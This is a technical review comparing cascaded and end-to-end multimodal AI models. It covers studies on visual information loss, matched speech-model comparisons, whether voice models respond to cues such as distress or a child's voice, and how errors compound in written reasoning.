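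Language models can also make good use of imperfect vectors. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the attention mechanism in three end-to-end models, so that the image vectors carried less context from the rest of the picture. The language model could largely make up for the missing context. Experiments are needed to determine whether text or vectors are more usable, and the answer may differ from task to task.

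### Do end-to-end models reason in text anyway?

A position paper by Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, argues that cascaded and end-to-end designs differ less than they seem to. Most end-to-end models encode the image once and then reason by generating text. Gao and colleagues contend that the encoding keeps what is easy to put into words, such as the kinds of object present and their rough layout, and loses geometry, connections between regions and fine strokes. If so, an end-to-end model is in effect reasoning from a description of the image, as a cascaded model does, although the description is never written out.

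Their mathematical argument begins with $z^*$, an ideal set of visual features for the task. They then take the features that could be reconstructed from what the language model receives, $\tilde{z}$, and bound the distance between the two:

$$\lVert z^* - \tilde{z} \rVert \leq \varepsilon_{\mathrm{enc}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{proj}}$$

The first term on the right is the vision encoder's error, and the second is the error from the layer that connects the encoder to the language model. They argue that the second term must be above zero because the connecting layer places images with the same meaning but different geometry very close together.

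This step does not work, because vectors can move closer together without losing information. Dividing every number in them by 1,000 brings them closer, and multiplying by 1,000 restores them exactly. Information disappears only if different images end up with the same vector, or with vectors so close that the computer's limited precision cannot separate them. Gao and colleagues assume that this happens, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

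#### The Turing Eye Test

The main experiment uses 490 images of four kinds: words made of the objects in a scene, distorted three-dimensional characters, characters in colour-blindness plates, and several Chinese characters fused into one. Of 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, 13 failed on every image at the first attempt and the other two got one image right. Giving three of the models worked examples hardly helped.

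Gao and colleagues then retrained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the four tasks. These are the percentages correct at the first attempt:

| Part retrained | Hidden words | 3D characters | Colour plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Connecting layer only | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Language model only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

This is good evidence that the vision encoder was the weak point on these tasks. It is also evidence against a collapse in the connecting layer, because that layer and the language model were unchanged and enough information still passed through them to solve most of the puzzles. Gao and colleagues could reply that the retrained encoder was recognising the characters itself and passing on something close to a word, which would fit their view that reasoning should happen during perception. They also report that the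 gains did not carry over to tasks in other visual styles.

Redundant detail is a simpler explanation for why models miss the hidden words. *SemVink* (2025) found that models could read hidden content in optical illusions about as well as people once the image was shrunk. At full size, repeated background detail filled hundreds of image positions and drew attention away from the larger shape. Gao and colleagues also found that shrinking the image raised accuracy, but shrinking and then re-enlarging it lowered accuracy. This explanation fits both results, since enlarging the image brings back the extra positions.

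The test is also narrower than the argument, because all four tasks involve reading characters and do not directly test counting, whether lines cross, or which regions connect. Gao and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that need fine spatial detail, and accept that reasoning in text suits captioning and questions about meaning.

#### Information that is present but unused

On other visual tasks, the information does reach the language model. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested end-to-end models on six tasks, including finding the same point in two images. The models often scored near chance, although their vision encoders contained the information they needed. Fu and colleagues also found that the visual representations at every layer supported about the same accuracy as the vision encoder's output. They conclude that the main problem is the language model's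 ability to interpret these representations. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the information needed to separate objects from their surroundings builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the information being lost before it reaches the language model.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested whether models fail because they depend on names. In their tasks, a model had to match a marked item in one image to one of four in another. Some items had obvious names, such as a bicycle pedal, a star or a celebrity's face. Others did not, such as the joint between two tubes of a bicycle frame, a random squiggle or a computer-generated face. They compared the model's answers with a probe, which simply picks the option whose internal vectors are most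 similar to those of the marked item. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in per cent, where guessing would give 25%:

| Item to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object part with a name | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object part without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shape | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggle | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrity's face | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
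| Unknown face | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The effect is clearest with the squiggles. The probe was right 86% of the time, but the model was right only 57% of the time, and only 38% when it wrote out its reasoning. The model made up descriptions of the shapes, which led it to wrong answers. A text-only reasoner relying on similar descriptions would probably do badly too.

The results for faces are weaker evidence that names matter. In this model, the gap between the probe and the best written answer was almost the same for celebrities (7.6 points) as for unknown people (8.4 points). The unknown faces may have been harder to tell apart. Smaller models in the same family had larger differences between the two groups.

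Shahgir and colleagues then taught the smallest Qwen3-VL model arbitrary names for the squiggles. Accuracy rose from 29% to 63% with random strings of letters and digits as names, and to 86% with the names of ordinary objects. This supports the idea that the model normally matches labels. But another version, trained directly on comparing squiggles, reached 98.7% on new squiggles and 99.4% on small mazes, which were absent from its training and for which it had no names. An ordinary end-to-end model can therefore learn to compare images without going through words, which contradicts the claim that the architecture prevents it.

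*Reasoning with Fewer Eyes* reports that attention to the image falls as text accumulates, and that a model can discard all the image vectors after writing a few tokens and keep its reasoning ability. The model then resembles the reasoner in a cascade, which has only words to work from. But it can still use the visual information that it mixed into its internal vectors for the question and the first words of the answer before the image vectors were discarded.

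The evidence supports a weaker version of the position paper's claim. End-to-end models, as currently trained, often reduce images to names and do poorly when no name fits. A good description of easily named things may therefore lose little. An end-to-end model has more information about unfamiliar shapes and exact positions, but may need specific training to use it.

### When the loss is wanted

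Leaving some information out can protect privacy. A person might ask whether a bus stop is crowded and send a photograph with recognisable faces in it. A description such as "six adults waiting, two of them sitting" answers the question without identifying anyone. Yang and colleagues mention this use in passing, calling captions "privacy-preserving semantic indices" for collections of images, but they do not test how much privacy captions provide.

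Let $S$ be the identity of a person in the photograph. The aim is now a description with high $I(C;Y)$ and low $I(C;S)$, and the data-processing inequality becomes a protection, because a reasoner given only the description cannot extract more information about $S$ than the description contains. An instruction not to identify people does not guarantee this, since a model that has the image may still be able to identify them.

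Shahgir and colleagues showed that a model can identify a person in a photograph without being asked to. They translated the internal vectors of Gemma3-12B into the nearest words, layer by layer, while the model processed a photograph of the singer Jungkook. In the later layers, his name appeared at the image positions, followed by "BTS", the name of his group, although the task was only to match faces. Other models may not do this, and InternVL3.5 couldn't recognise most of the celebrities in the study. When a model does identify someone, keeping the name out of its answer depends on its training to withhold it.

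Leaving out the name does not by itself make $I(C;S)$ small. Suppose a photograph shows one of 64 employees, all equally likely, so that identifying the person takes 6 bits of information. If the description mentions red hair and glasses and only two employees fit, it provides 5 of those bits. A rota showing which of the two was at work that day would then identify the person. To keep $I(C;S)$ small, the describer would have to leave out distinguishing details as well as names, and some of those details may be needed for the answer.

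Converting the photograph to text also hides the face only from whoever receives the text. The describer still processes the face, so it matters who runs it and whether they keep the photograph. If the same company runs both the describer and the reasoner, it has the photograph anyway.

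## What speech systems show when the reasoning model is held constant

An image cascade's score depends heavily on which details the describer includes, because a photograph has no standard text version. In a speech cascade, a speech recogniser replaces the describer and produces a transcript, which is the natural text version of speech. Researchers can pair the recogniser with the same language model that an end-to-end speech model contains, so any remaining difference between the two systems comes mainly from how the sound reaches the language model.

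Billa, an unaffiliated researcher, ran this kind of matched comparison in February 2026 on four end-to-end models, Ultravox v0.6, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all older than the leading voice models of late 2026. All five cascades used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Three paired it with the language model built into one of the open-weight systems: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal. The other two used Qwen2.5-7B, one with a large version of Whisper (the "strong" cascade) and one with a small version (the "weak" cascade). Gemini had no matched cascade because its language model is not available separately.

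On four of the six tasks, the words should be enough to answer, which means the information surplus of the recording over the transcript should be close to zero. These tasks were trivia questions, news topics, positive or negative sentiment, and common-sense questions, all read by synthetic voices. The other two used actors' voices from television: naming the emotion in lines from *Friends*, and detecting sarcasm. These are the scores in per cent:

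| System | Trivia | News topic | Sentiment | Common sense | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cascade | 38.8 | 85.0 | 88.5 | 79.3 | 51.8 | 60.0 |
| Weak cascade | 36.2 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 78.7 | 51.3 | 59.6 |
| Ultravox | 37.5 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 70.5 | 39.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.2 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 62.8 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 14.9 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 61.1 | 30.2 | 61.0 |
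| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 | 83.6 | 89.7 | 80.2 | 51.9 | 68.1 |

Neither cascade in the table is matched, so the gaps partly reflect differences between language models. For example, the strong cascade beats Ultravox by almost 9 points on common sense. But Ultravox's error rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the cascade with its own Llama model.

### Same answers and same mistakes

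Two systems can have equal scores and still get different questions right. Billa therefore compared their answers one by one, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the systems agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance. With four equally common news topics, $p_e$ is 0.25, so two systems that agree on 95% of stories have a kappa of about 0.93.

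Ultravox and its matched cascade agreed with a kappa of 0.78 on common sense and 0.75 on sentiment. When Billa compared Ultravox with the strong cascade, which has a different language model, the common-sense kappa was only 0.65. An unmatched comparison would have made the two designs look more different than they are.

The mistakes are even more alike. When Ultravox and its matched cascade both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the error came from the language model. For example, both systems filed a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft under business, when the right answer was science and technology. Random choice among three wrong categories would match a third of the time, but this is a weak baseline because some categories are easy to confuse. Pairs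 with different language models are a better comparison, and matched pairs consistently shared more wrong answers than they did.

Qwen2-Audio behaved less like a cascade. Its kappa with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the tasks where words should be enough, and matching the language model lowered kappa for sentiment from 0.62 to 0.54. Billa attributes the difference to the architecture. Training on audio may instead have changed the language model inside Qwen2-Audio, so that it no longer matches the Qwen2-7B in the cascade. The difference did not help on sarcasm, where the two systems barely agreed (0.05) and Qwen2-Audio answered a yes-or-no question correctly 52.8% of the time.

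### Background noise

Billa also added the babble of several people talking. At the loudest setting, 0 decibels, the babble was as loud as the speaker. The strong cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points, depending on the task. The end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and common sense.

Gemini scored highest on clean recordings in those two tasks, but its scores fell fastest as noise increased. On the sentiment task, with the two voices used for the noise test, it scored 2.0 points above the strong cascade on clean recordings and 5.6 points below it at 0 decibels. A developer who compared the two systems only on clean recordings would therefore have chosen the one less suited to a crowded room.

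Billa attributes the cascade's advantage to Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio. If that is right, the advantage comes more from the quality of one recogniser than from the cascade design, and a cascade with a weaker recogniser could lose it.

### Emotion and sarcasm

When the answer depended on how someone spoke, the open-weight end-to-end models mostly scored below the strong cascade, although they should have had the advantage because the cascade had only the words. On emotion, all three scored 8 to 22 points lower. On sarcasm, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio also scored lower, while Phi-4-Multimodal scored 1 point higher. Gemini tied with the cascade on emotion and led by 8.1 points on sarcasm, but it had no matched cascade, so we can't tell how much of that lead came from hearing the voice.

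Ultravox agreed with its matched cascade less often on these tasks, with a kappa of 0.52 for emotion and 0.55 for sarcasm. The voice, or the process of turning it into vectors, changed Ultravox's answers but did not make them better than the strong cascade's.

*CBT-Audio* (2026), a later test on real therapy sessions, found somewhat more favourable results when models estimated how distressed patients were. Models did not consistently do better with recordings alone than with transcripts alone, but adding the recording to the transcript could help. A model may therefore make better use of a voice when it doesn't also have to work out the words.

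### Looking for a transcript inside the model

To find out why Ultravox behaves so much like a cascade, Billa examined its internal vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers to turn them into words. At the audio positions, almost nothing readable appeared in Ultravox's first sixteen layers. By the last layer examined, 34% of the decoded words were in the true transcript. For Qwen2-Audio, the figure peaked at 23%.

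Billa then had a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B do the tasks from the words read out of Ultravox. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly (0.94), because a few keywords such as "football" or "stocks" identify the topic. Agreement fell to 0.25 on common sense and 0.14 on sentiment, where missing a "not" can reverse the answer. On those tasks, Ultravox must use information that this readout misses.

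*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) reports similar internal text in models that were not trained to transcribe. The models learned to continue sequences that switch between speech and writing. In one model, the correct word was among the ten most likely readings at some layer for about 62% of spoken words. The figure was below 6% in comparable models trained without the mixed sequences or without starting from a text model. Speech models therefore seem to turn speech into text internally because they are built on text models and trained on sequences that mix the two.

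A model can contain text representations without relying on them, so Billa tested for reliance using LEACE. This method removes the directions in a model's vectors from which a simple predictor could recover chosen information. Removing the directions that predict text lowered the scores of both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio to roughly 0% on every task. Removing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's score on news topics by only 4.0 points. Billa concludes that the text representations are causally necessary.

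The zero scores are too low to support exactly that conclusion. A model that had lost only the speaker's words could still guess and be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. Billa removed the directions both while the models processed the audio and while they wrote their answers, so the procedure probably left them unable to answer at all. The random control also lowered Ultravox's scores on some tasks, by 12 points on common sense and 22 on emotion. The agreement between matched systems is stronger evidence that Ultravox works much like a cascade.

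The experiment also shows that the models retain information about the voice. Even at the last layer, a simple predictor could recover much of the loudness and some of the pitch. Yet removing both lowered Ultravox's scores by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm. Billa attributes this to training that does little to reward the use of such information, and suggests training on pairs of recordings with the same words but different delivery.

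### What a voice tells that a transcript leaves out

Someone who says "everything's fine" while crying may need help. A child who asks how to use a power drill should get a different answer than an adult would. Audio can also reveal sarcasm, slurred speech, a speaker's identity, or other people in the room. An ordinary transcript omits nearly all of this, so a cascade that passes on only the words cannot respond to it. Several studies from 2026 tested whether newer end-to-end models respond to these cues.

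*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two Qwen3.5 Omni models in simulated phone calls. In one, the model played an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller tearfully insisted that nothing was wrong. Every model ended the call in each of its five runs. When a frightened customer authorised a transfer of $8,400, the models approved it in 19 of 20 runs. They also always signed up a volunteer whose agreement was plainly sarcastic.

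Three of the four models could detect the emotion in the speaker's voice when asked about it directly. Asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, they usually answered yes for these recordings and much less often for neutral readings of the same words. An explicit instruction not to approve a transfer on words alone if the customer sounded pressured led to escalation in 15 of 20 runs. The equivalent instruction to the dispatcher kept the line open in only one of 20. The experiment was small, with synthetic voices and three scenarios. The dispatcher's basic instructions also described the call as "short" and "routine", which may have made the models more likely to hang up.

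A much larger test by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, found the same gap between identifying a cue in the audio and acting on it. They wrote requests that would be harmless from an adult in a quiet room, then changed the speaker or the background. They reminded every model that the right response might depend on the sound. The table shows how often, as a percentage, Gemini-3-Pro identified each cue when asked, how often its answer took the cue into account, and how often it did so when the cue was also written out.

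| Cue | Identified when asked | Acted on when heard | Acted on when written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Slurred speech | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| Child in the background | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
| Angry speaker | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |

Gemini-3-Flash did better with children's voices (49.3%) and slightly better with angry speakers (20.0%), but some models did far worse. Qwen3-Omni recognised a child's voice 90% of the time but adjusted its answer only 0.5% of the time. GPT-4o-Audio answered all the children's requests directly. Anger is a different problem, because even with a written note that the speaker was angry, the models often explained how to use a sharp knife without calming the speaker first. Most of the voices were synthetic, but when Wang and colleagues replaced some with human recordings, the average scores changed by about 3 points at most.

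### Do the newest models use what they hear?

Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested 28 end-to-end systems in September 2026, in 183 scenarios such as calls to banks, pharmacies and power companies. The caller's words stayed the same while the sound changed, and with it the action that the system should take. For 23 of the systems, Mangla could run the same model on the exact transcript, which makes this close to a matched comparison. The test statistic is

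$$(A_s - T_s) - (A_c - T_c)$$

where $A_s$ is the system's score with audio and $T_s$ its score with the transcript. $A_c$ and $T_c$ are the corresponding scores for a cascade of Whisper and a text-only model. Subtracting the cascade's difference allows for changes that come only from transcription errors. A system passes if the result is reliably above zero.

Eleven of the 23 passed, so some current models act on sound in ways that a cascade can't. Only one of the seven systems built for live conversation passed. When the sound was a reason for caution, the 28 systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for the cascade. In one call, a customer agreed to have the power disconnected while a medical monitor beeped. The four leading systems all identified the monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection, and none applied the hold that the rules require.

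Further analyses, which Mangla labels exploratory, suggest that models need to be told how a sound should affect their response. The four leading systems did clearly better than the cascade on emotional calls when the instructions stated this rule, but showed no detectable advantage when it was left implicit. They also responded much better to panic and gasping than to quieter signs such as confusion and resignation. Even when they recognised the caller's state, they followed the words instead in 6% of cases of acute alarm and 52% of the quieter cases.

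Recording quality is a weakness of this study. Another AI model vetted most of the clips, and it agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips they also rated. Some of the cues may therefore have been hard to hear, but volunteers identified the cue in 82% of the synthetic clips they played.

### Writing the tone into the transcript

The first model in a cascade could add notes to the transcript, such as "the speaker sounds like a child" or "crying". Mangla tried something similar by giving a text-only model a written description of the caller's delivery. On emotional calls with no stated rule, that model acted correctly 76% of the time, while no end-to-end system exceeded 57% without a description. The descriptions came from the test's own specifications, so they were more reliable than those a cascade's first model would write.

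The results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how a cascade would perform with a describer that makes mistakes. Gemini-3-Pro identified a child's voice 83.1% of the time and responded properly to a written label 85.0% of the time. If those rates were independent, running the model once to label the voice and again to answer would produce a suitable response about 71% of the time, compared with 39.5% when it heard the child and answered in one step. The estimate ignores adults mislabelled as children, who would get needlessly cautious answers. It still suggests that a cascade with a good describer of voices could be safer than many current end-to-end models, even on tasks that should favour end-to-end models.

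Training may also close the gap. *ParaBridge* (2026) gives examples of a trained speech model that recognises a child's voice and suggests adult supervision, whereas the untrained version gives instructions for something dangerous. The examples are selected, so they do not show how often the training works.

### When hearing the speaker does harm

A transcript also removes information that a system ought to ignore. Wang and colleagues played models two speakers with identical qualifications or circumstances and asked for a judgement. On questions about criminality, Gemini-3-Pro avoided an unjustified preference 97.3% of the time when English text stated the demographic difference, but 27.9% when only the voices conveyed it. The questions had no explicit neutral option, which exaggerates the bias, but adding one raised the average rate of fair answers on the voice questions only from 2.8%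 to 14.3%. The reasoner in a cascade cannot favour one accent over another if the accent never reaches it, though the recogniser may still make more mistakes with some accents than with others.

Voices also reveal private facts. Gemini-3-Flash guessed speakers' income bracket correctly 51.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Most models rarely refused such requests. But a shared assistant can need to recognise a speaker's voice, for example to keep a secret that one person has told it from everyone else. Even the best system, Gemini-3-Pro, revealed the secret to impostors about 36% of the time in English.

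Speech can weaken safeguards even when the risk lies entirely in the words. When asked to repeat, format or save details such as account numbers, Gemini-3-Pro disclosed them in 23.9% of written requests and 77.7% of clearly spoken ones. Transcribing spoken requests first might restore the stronger protection seen with text. But models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text.

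### What developers test

Developers publish little about whether their voice models act on tone. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models it introduced in July 2026. For one set of safety tests, OpenAI transcribed real users' audio, generated the model's response and graded it. It is unclear from the card whether the model received the audio or the transcript. In another set, the models received audio that OpenAI made by writing text prompts based on its safety policies and converting them into speech. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.98 on self-harm in that set, up from 0.72 for its predecessor. This is good evidence that the model handles dangerous words when someone speaks them, but weak evidence about how it responds when a caller's words are harmless and only their voice signals danger.

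OpenAI's testers also tried child-like voices and requests to identify speakers, but the card gives no figures for either. According to the card, the GPT-Live models can hand harder work to other models. If they pass on only text, that part of the system is a cascade, and the speaker's tone is lost unless GPT-Live describes it.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), reports scores for conversation, reasoning about audio and calling software functions, but none for responding to distress or a child's voice. In a post for developers, *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Google says the model is better than its predecessor at recognising pitch and pace. That is compatible with Bartelds and colleagues' finding that the model recognised that the caller was crying and ended the call.

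## How errors build up in each design

The arithmetic of compounding errors is easiest to show for a cascade, but most of it also applies to a single network that writes out its reasoning. Fang and colleagues, however, repeated the common claim that end-to-end models avoid these errors.

### The accuracy of a cascade

Call a description correct if it contains every detail the question needs and gets each one right. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct description, $r_1$ the reasoner's accuracy when the description is correct, and $r_0$ its accuracy when the description is wrong. The accuracy of the whole cascade is

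$$a = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0$$

With $p = 0.9$, $r_1 = 0.9$ and $r_0 = 0.1$, this gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so two models that each do their own job correctly nine times in ten are right together about eight times in ten. A perfect reasoner ($r_1 = 1$) would raise the total only to 0.91, because it would still receive a wrong description one time in ten.

The value of $r_0$ depends on the question. Guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and a quarter of the time with four options. For a question about danger, $r_0$ may be close to zero, because a description that omits the hazard reads like a description of a safe scene.

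The chance of a correct description falls quickly as the number of necessary details grows. Suppose the answer depends on ten details and the describer captures each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The description then includes all ten with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, and the accuracy of the cascade drops to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. To get $p$ back to 0.9, the describer would have to capture each detail about 99% of the time. Real omissions probably cluster, since a blurred photograph or a short caption loses several details at once. All ten would then be present more than 60% of the time, but at most 95%.

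### A second look at the image

A reasoner that can ask for another look gets a chance to repair a wrong description. Let $c$ be the chance that the second look repairs a wrong description and $h$ the chance that it spoils a correct one. The new chance of a correct description is

$$p' = p(1-h) + (1-p)\,c$$

With $p = 0.9$, $c = 0.4$ and $h = 0$, $p'$ is 0.94 and the cascade's accuracy rises from 0.82 to about 0.85. The gain disappears if the second look also makes 4.4% of the correct descriptions wrong, because there are nine times as many correct descriptions as wrong ones.

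The system can correct an error only if it re-examines the right detail and gets a different result. In the kitchen example, if the describer reports that the towel is across the room, little would prompt the reasoner to send a follow-up question about it. Even if the reasoner does send one, the same describer may repeat the mistake. This may be why the follow-up questions in *Be My Eyes* added so little.

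An end-to-end model can look at the image again without asking another model, but it has the same difficulty. *From Seeing to Thinking* (Juncheng Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that matches the side of length 73 to the wrong angle in a geometry problem. The model checks the diagram repeatedly and makes the same match each time, so its reasoning gets longer without getting closer to the answer. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but every check uses the output of the same vision encoder, so there is no reason to expect the second look to be independent of the first.

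### How written reasoning accumulates errors

In an end-to-end model, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Once the model has written that the towel is well clear of the flame, that sentence influences everything after it, just as a describer's sentence would in a cascaded design. If an answer takes twenty steps and each is right 98% of the time when the earlier ones are right, the whole chain is right about 67% of the time. The model may do better than this, depending on how often it goes back to the image and corrects itself.

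Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, tested the effect of written reasoning on 12 kinds of task, using 14 ordinary end-to-end models and 8 multimodal reasoning models. They asked the ordinary models to answer either directly or after reasoning in writing. This is a clean comparison because the network stays the same and only the instruction changes. The average effects were:

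| Task | Change with written reasoning (points) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions needing outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Locating a described object | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

Written reasoning helped where much of the problem could be worked out in text and hurt where the answer depended mostly on seeing what was in the image. In one counting example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven of the nine objects in the picture, then counted its own list and answered seven. On tasks with several images, the gain came partly from the models describing each image in words and then reasoning from the descriptions, which resembles a cascade.

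Jin and colleagues also examined how often models question themselves. They divided each chain of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 flag remarks that questioned the reading of the image ("Let me double-check the image") or the argument. Doubts about the argument peaked in the middle of the chain, while doubts about the image declined steadily from the start. A model therefore becomes less likely to reconsider a misreading as the chain goes on.

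#### Reasoning models compared with their originals

Training a model to reason seems to have a similar drawback. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight multimodal reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from, on five perception benchmarks. The reasoning models hallucinated more often, describing things that were not in the image. This held for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Perception declined less in models trained only with reinforcement learning than in those that went through supervised fine-tuning first.

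Liu and colleagues built RH-Bench, which has 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test perception. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, R1-Onevision had the lowest perception score (55.7%) and ThinkLite-VL the highest (63.3%). R1-Onevision was trained on reasoning written from captions, which may have taught it to produce text that sounds based on the image even when it isn't, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

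Liu and colleagues then changed the length of the reasoning in five of the models. One of their methods took the average internal vectors during long and short reasoning, $S_{\text{long}}$ and $S_{\text{short}}$, and shifted the model's vectors along the difference:

$$S' = S + \alpha\,(S_{\text{long}} - S_{\text{short}})$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the reasoning longer and a negative one makes it shorter. As length increased, accuracy generally rose and then fell, and it peaked at shorter lengths on perception questions than on reasoning questions. Leaving the reasoning block empty also lowered scores on both kinds of question. This suggests that these models need some written reasoning even to report what is in a picture, but scores may also have dropped because the models had learned to answer after reasoning and an empty block was unfamiliar input.

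Liu and colleagues summarised the trade-off by rescaling perception and reasoning accuracy to run from 0 to 1, plotting one against the other at different lengths, and measuring the area under the curve. The area reflects how well a model balances the two more than how accurate it is. ThinkLite-VL had the best perception score but an area of only 0.52, while Ocean-R1-7B had the largest area, 0.63, with a perception score of 62.3%.

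#### Where in the reasoning the inventions occur

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (March 2026), Ma, Suo and colleagues looked for the passages in which models hallucinate, working mainly with R1-Onevision-7B. They asked it to describe images in detail and scored the reasoning and the final answer separately for invented objects. The correlation between the two scores was above 0.96. It would be high in any case, because the final answer to such a request probably repeats much of the reasoning, but it does show that the model rarely removed invented objects before answering.

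Ma and colleagues then divided the reasoning into ordinary and associative passages. In associative passages, the model moves from what is visible to what might go with it. GPT-5 labelled the passages, and three graduate-level annotators checked the labels. Associative passages had about five times the hallucination rate of ordinary ones. The two measurements may overlap, because mentioning an absent object is likely to make a passage look associative.

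A further experiment makes the result more convincing. For each word the model is about to write, Ma and colleagues compute a score they call visual entropy:

$$E(y, v) = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(y)\log p_i(y)$$

Here $m$ is the number of image positions and $p_i(y)$ is the probability of word $y$ when the model's output layer is applied to image position $i$. Ma and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the model is uncertain whether the image supports the word. When the score passes a threshold, their method multiplies the probabilities of high-entropy words by $e^{-\alpha E}$ to lower them.

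On another model, PixelReasoner-7B, correcting only the steps with high visual entropy reduced a standard hallucination score from 22.0 to 15.4 and raised accuracy on MathVista from 62.6% to 64.0%. Correcting only the other steps left the hallucination score almost unchanged, at 21.8. Correcting every step reduced the score to 16.1 but lowered MathVista accuracy to 61.4%. Most of the hallucinations that the correction can remove therefore seem to come from the steps with high visual entropy.

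### Do attention weights explain the errors?

All three studies found that models pay little attention to the image while reasoning, and Liu and colleagues treat this as a cause of hallucination. In the reasoning models they examined, attention moved from the image to the instructions. Jin and colleagues found that attention moved to the reasoning text as that text grew longer. Ma and colleagues found that when R1-Onevision wrote its final answers, the image received less than 4% of the attention divided between image and reasoning.

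Attention weights alone can't support this causal reading. They add up to one, so the image's share tends to fall as the text gets longer, even if the model's use of the image hasn't changed. If attention were spread evenly over 400 image positions and 100 text positions, the image would get 80%. After another 1,500 tokens of reasoning, it would get 20%.

A model may still have the visual information when its attention weight on the image is low, because earlier tokens can carry it, as in *Reasoning with Fewer Eyes*. Changing the length of the reasoning doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because it also changes the text and the number of chances to make a mistake.

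A better test is to change the attention directly, which Ma and colleagues did in one comparison. They used an existing method, PAI, to steer PixelReasoner's attention towards the image during associative steps, and the hallucination score fell from 22.0 to 19.6. Attention therefore appears to have some effect, but their own method, which adjusts word choice instead of steering attention, reduced the score by nearly three times as much. They also point out that attention to the image declines in models that don't write out their reasoning, so the decline can't be what distinguishes reasoning models.

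### Separating errors of seeing from errors of reasoning

A better reasoner will help little if most failures start with a misreading. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure misreadings and reasoning errors separately on abstract puzzles. In Mini-ARC, the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver decides whether a drawing fits a concept shown in examples, and in ACRE, it works out which objects make a board light up.

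In the first version, a model tried to solve the puzzles from the images alone. In the second, a model described each image separately, so that it could not work out the rule while describing, and the solver then received these descriptions along with the original images. The comparison shows what a separate description stage contributes, although the second version was not a cascade because the solver still had the images. With GPT-4o, success rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. With LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, it rose from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE.

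Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Their counts allow a rough estimate of $p$ and $r_1$, if we treat every solved puzzle as one the model had read correctly. The figures are percentages:

| Puzzles | Input to the solver | Read correctly ($p$) | Solved when read correctly ($r_1$) | Solved overall |
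|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | Images | 22 | 55 | 12 |
| Mini-ARC | Images and descriptions | 52 | 50 | 26 |
| Bongard-LOGO | Images | 68 | 91 | 62 |
| Bongard-LOGO | Images and descriptions | 87 | 84 | 73 |
| ACRE | Images | 36 | 67 | 24 |
| ACRE | Images and LLaVA-1.5's descriptions | 50 | 72 | 36 |
| ACRE | Images and GPT-4o's descriptions | 100 | 82 | 82 |

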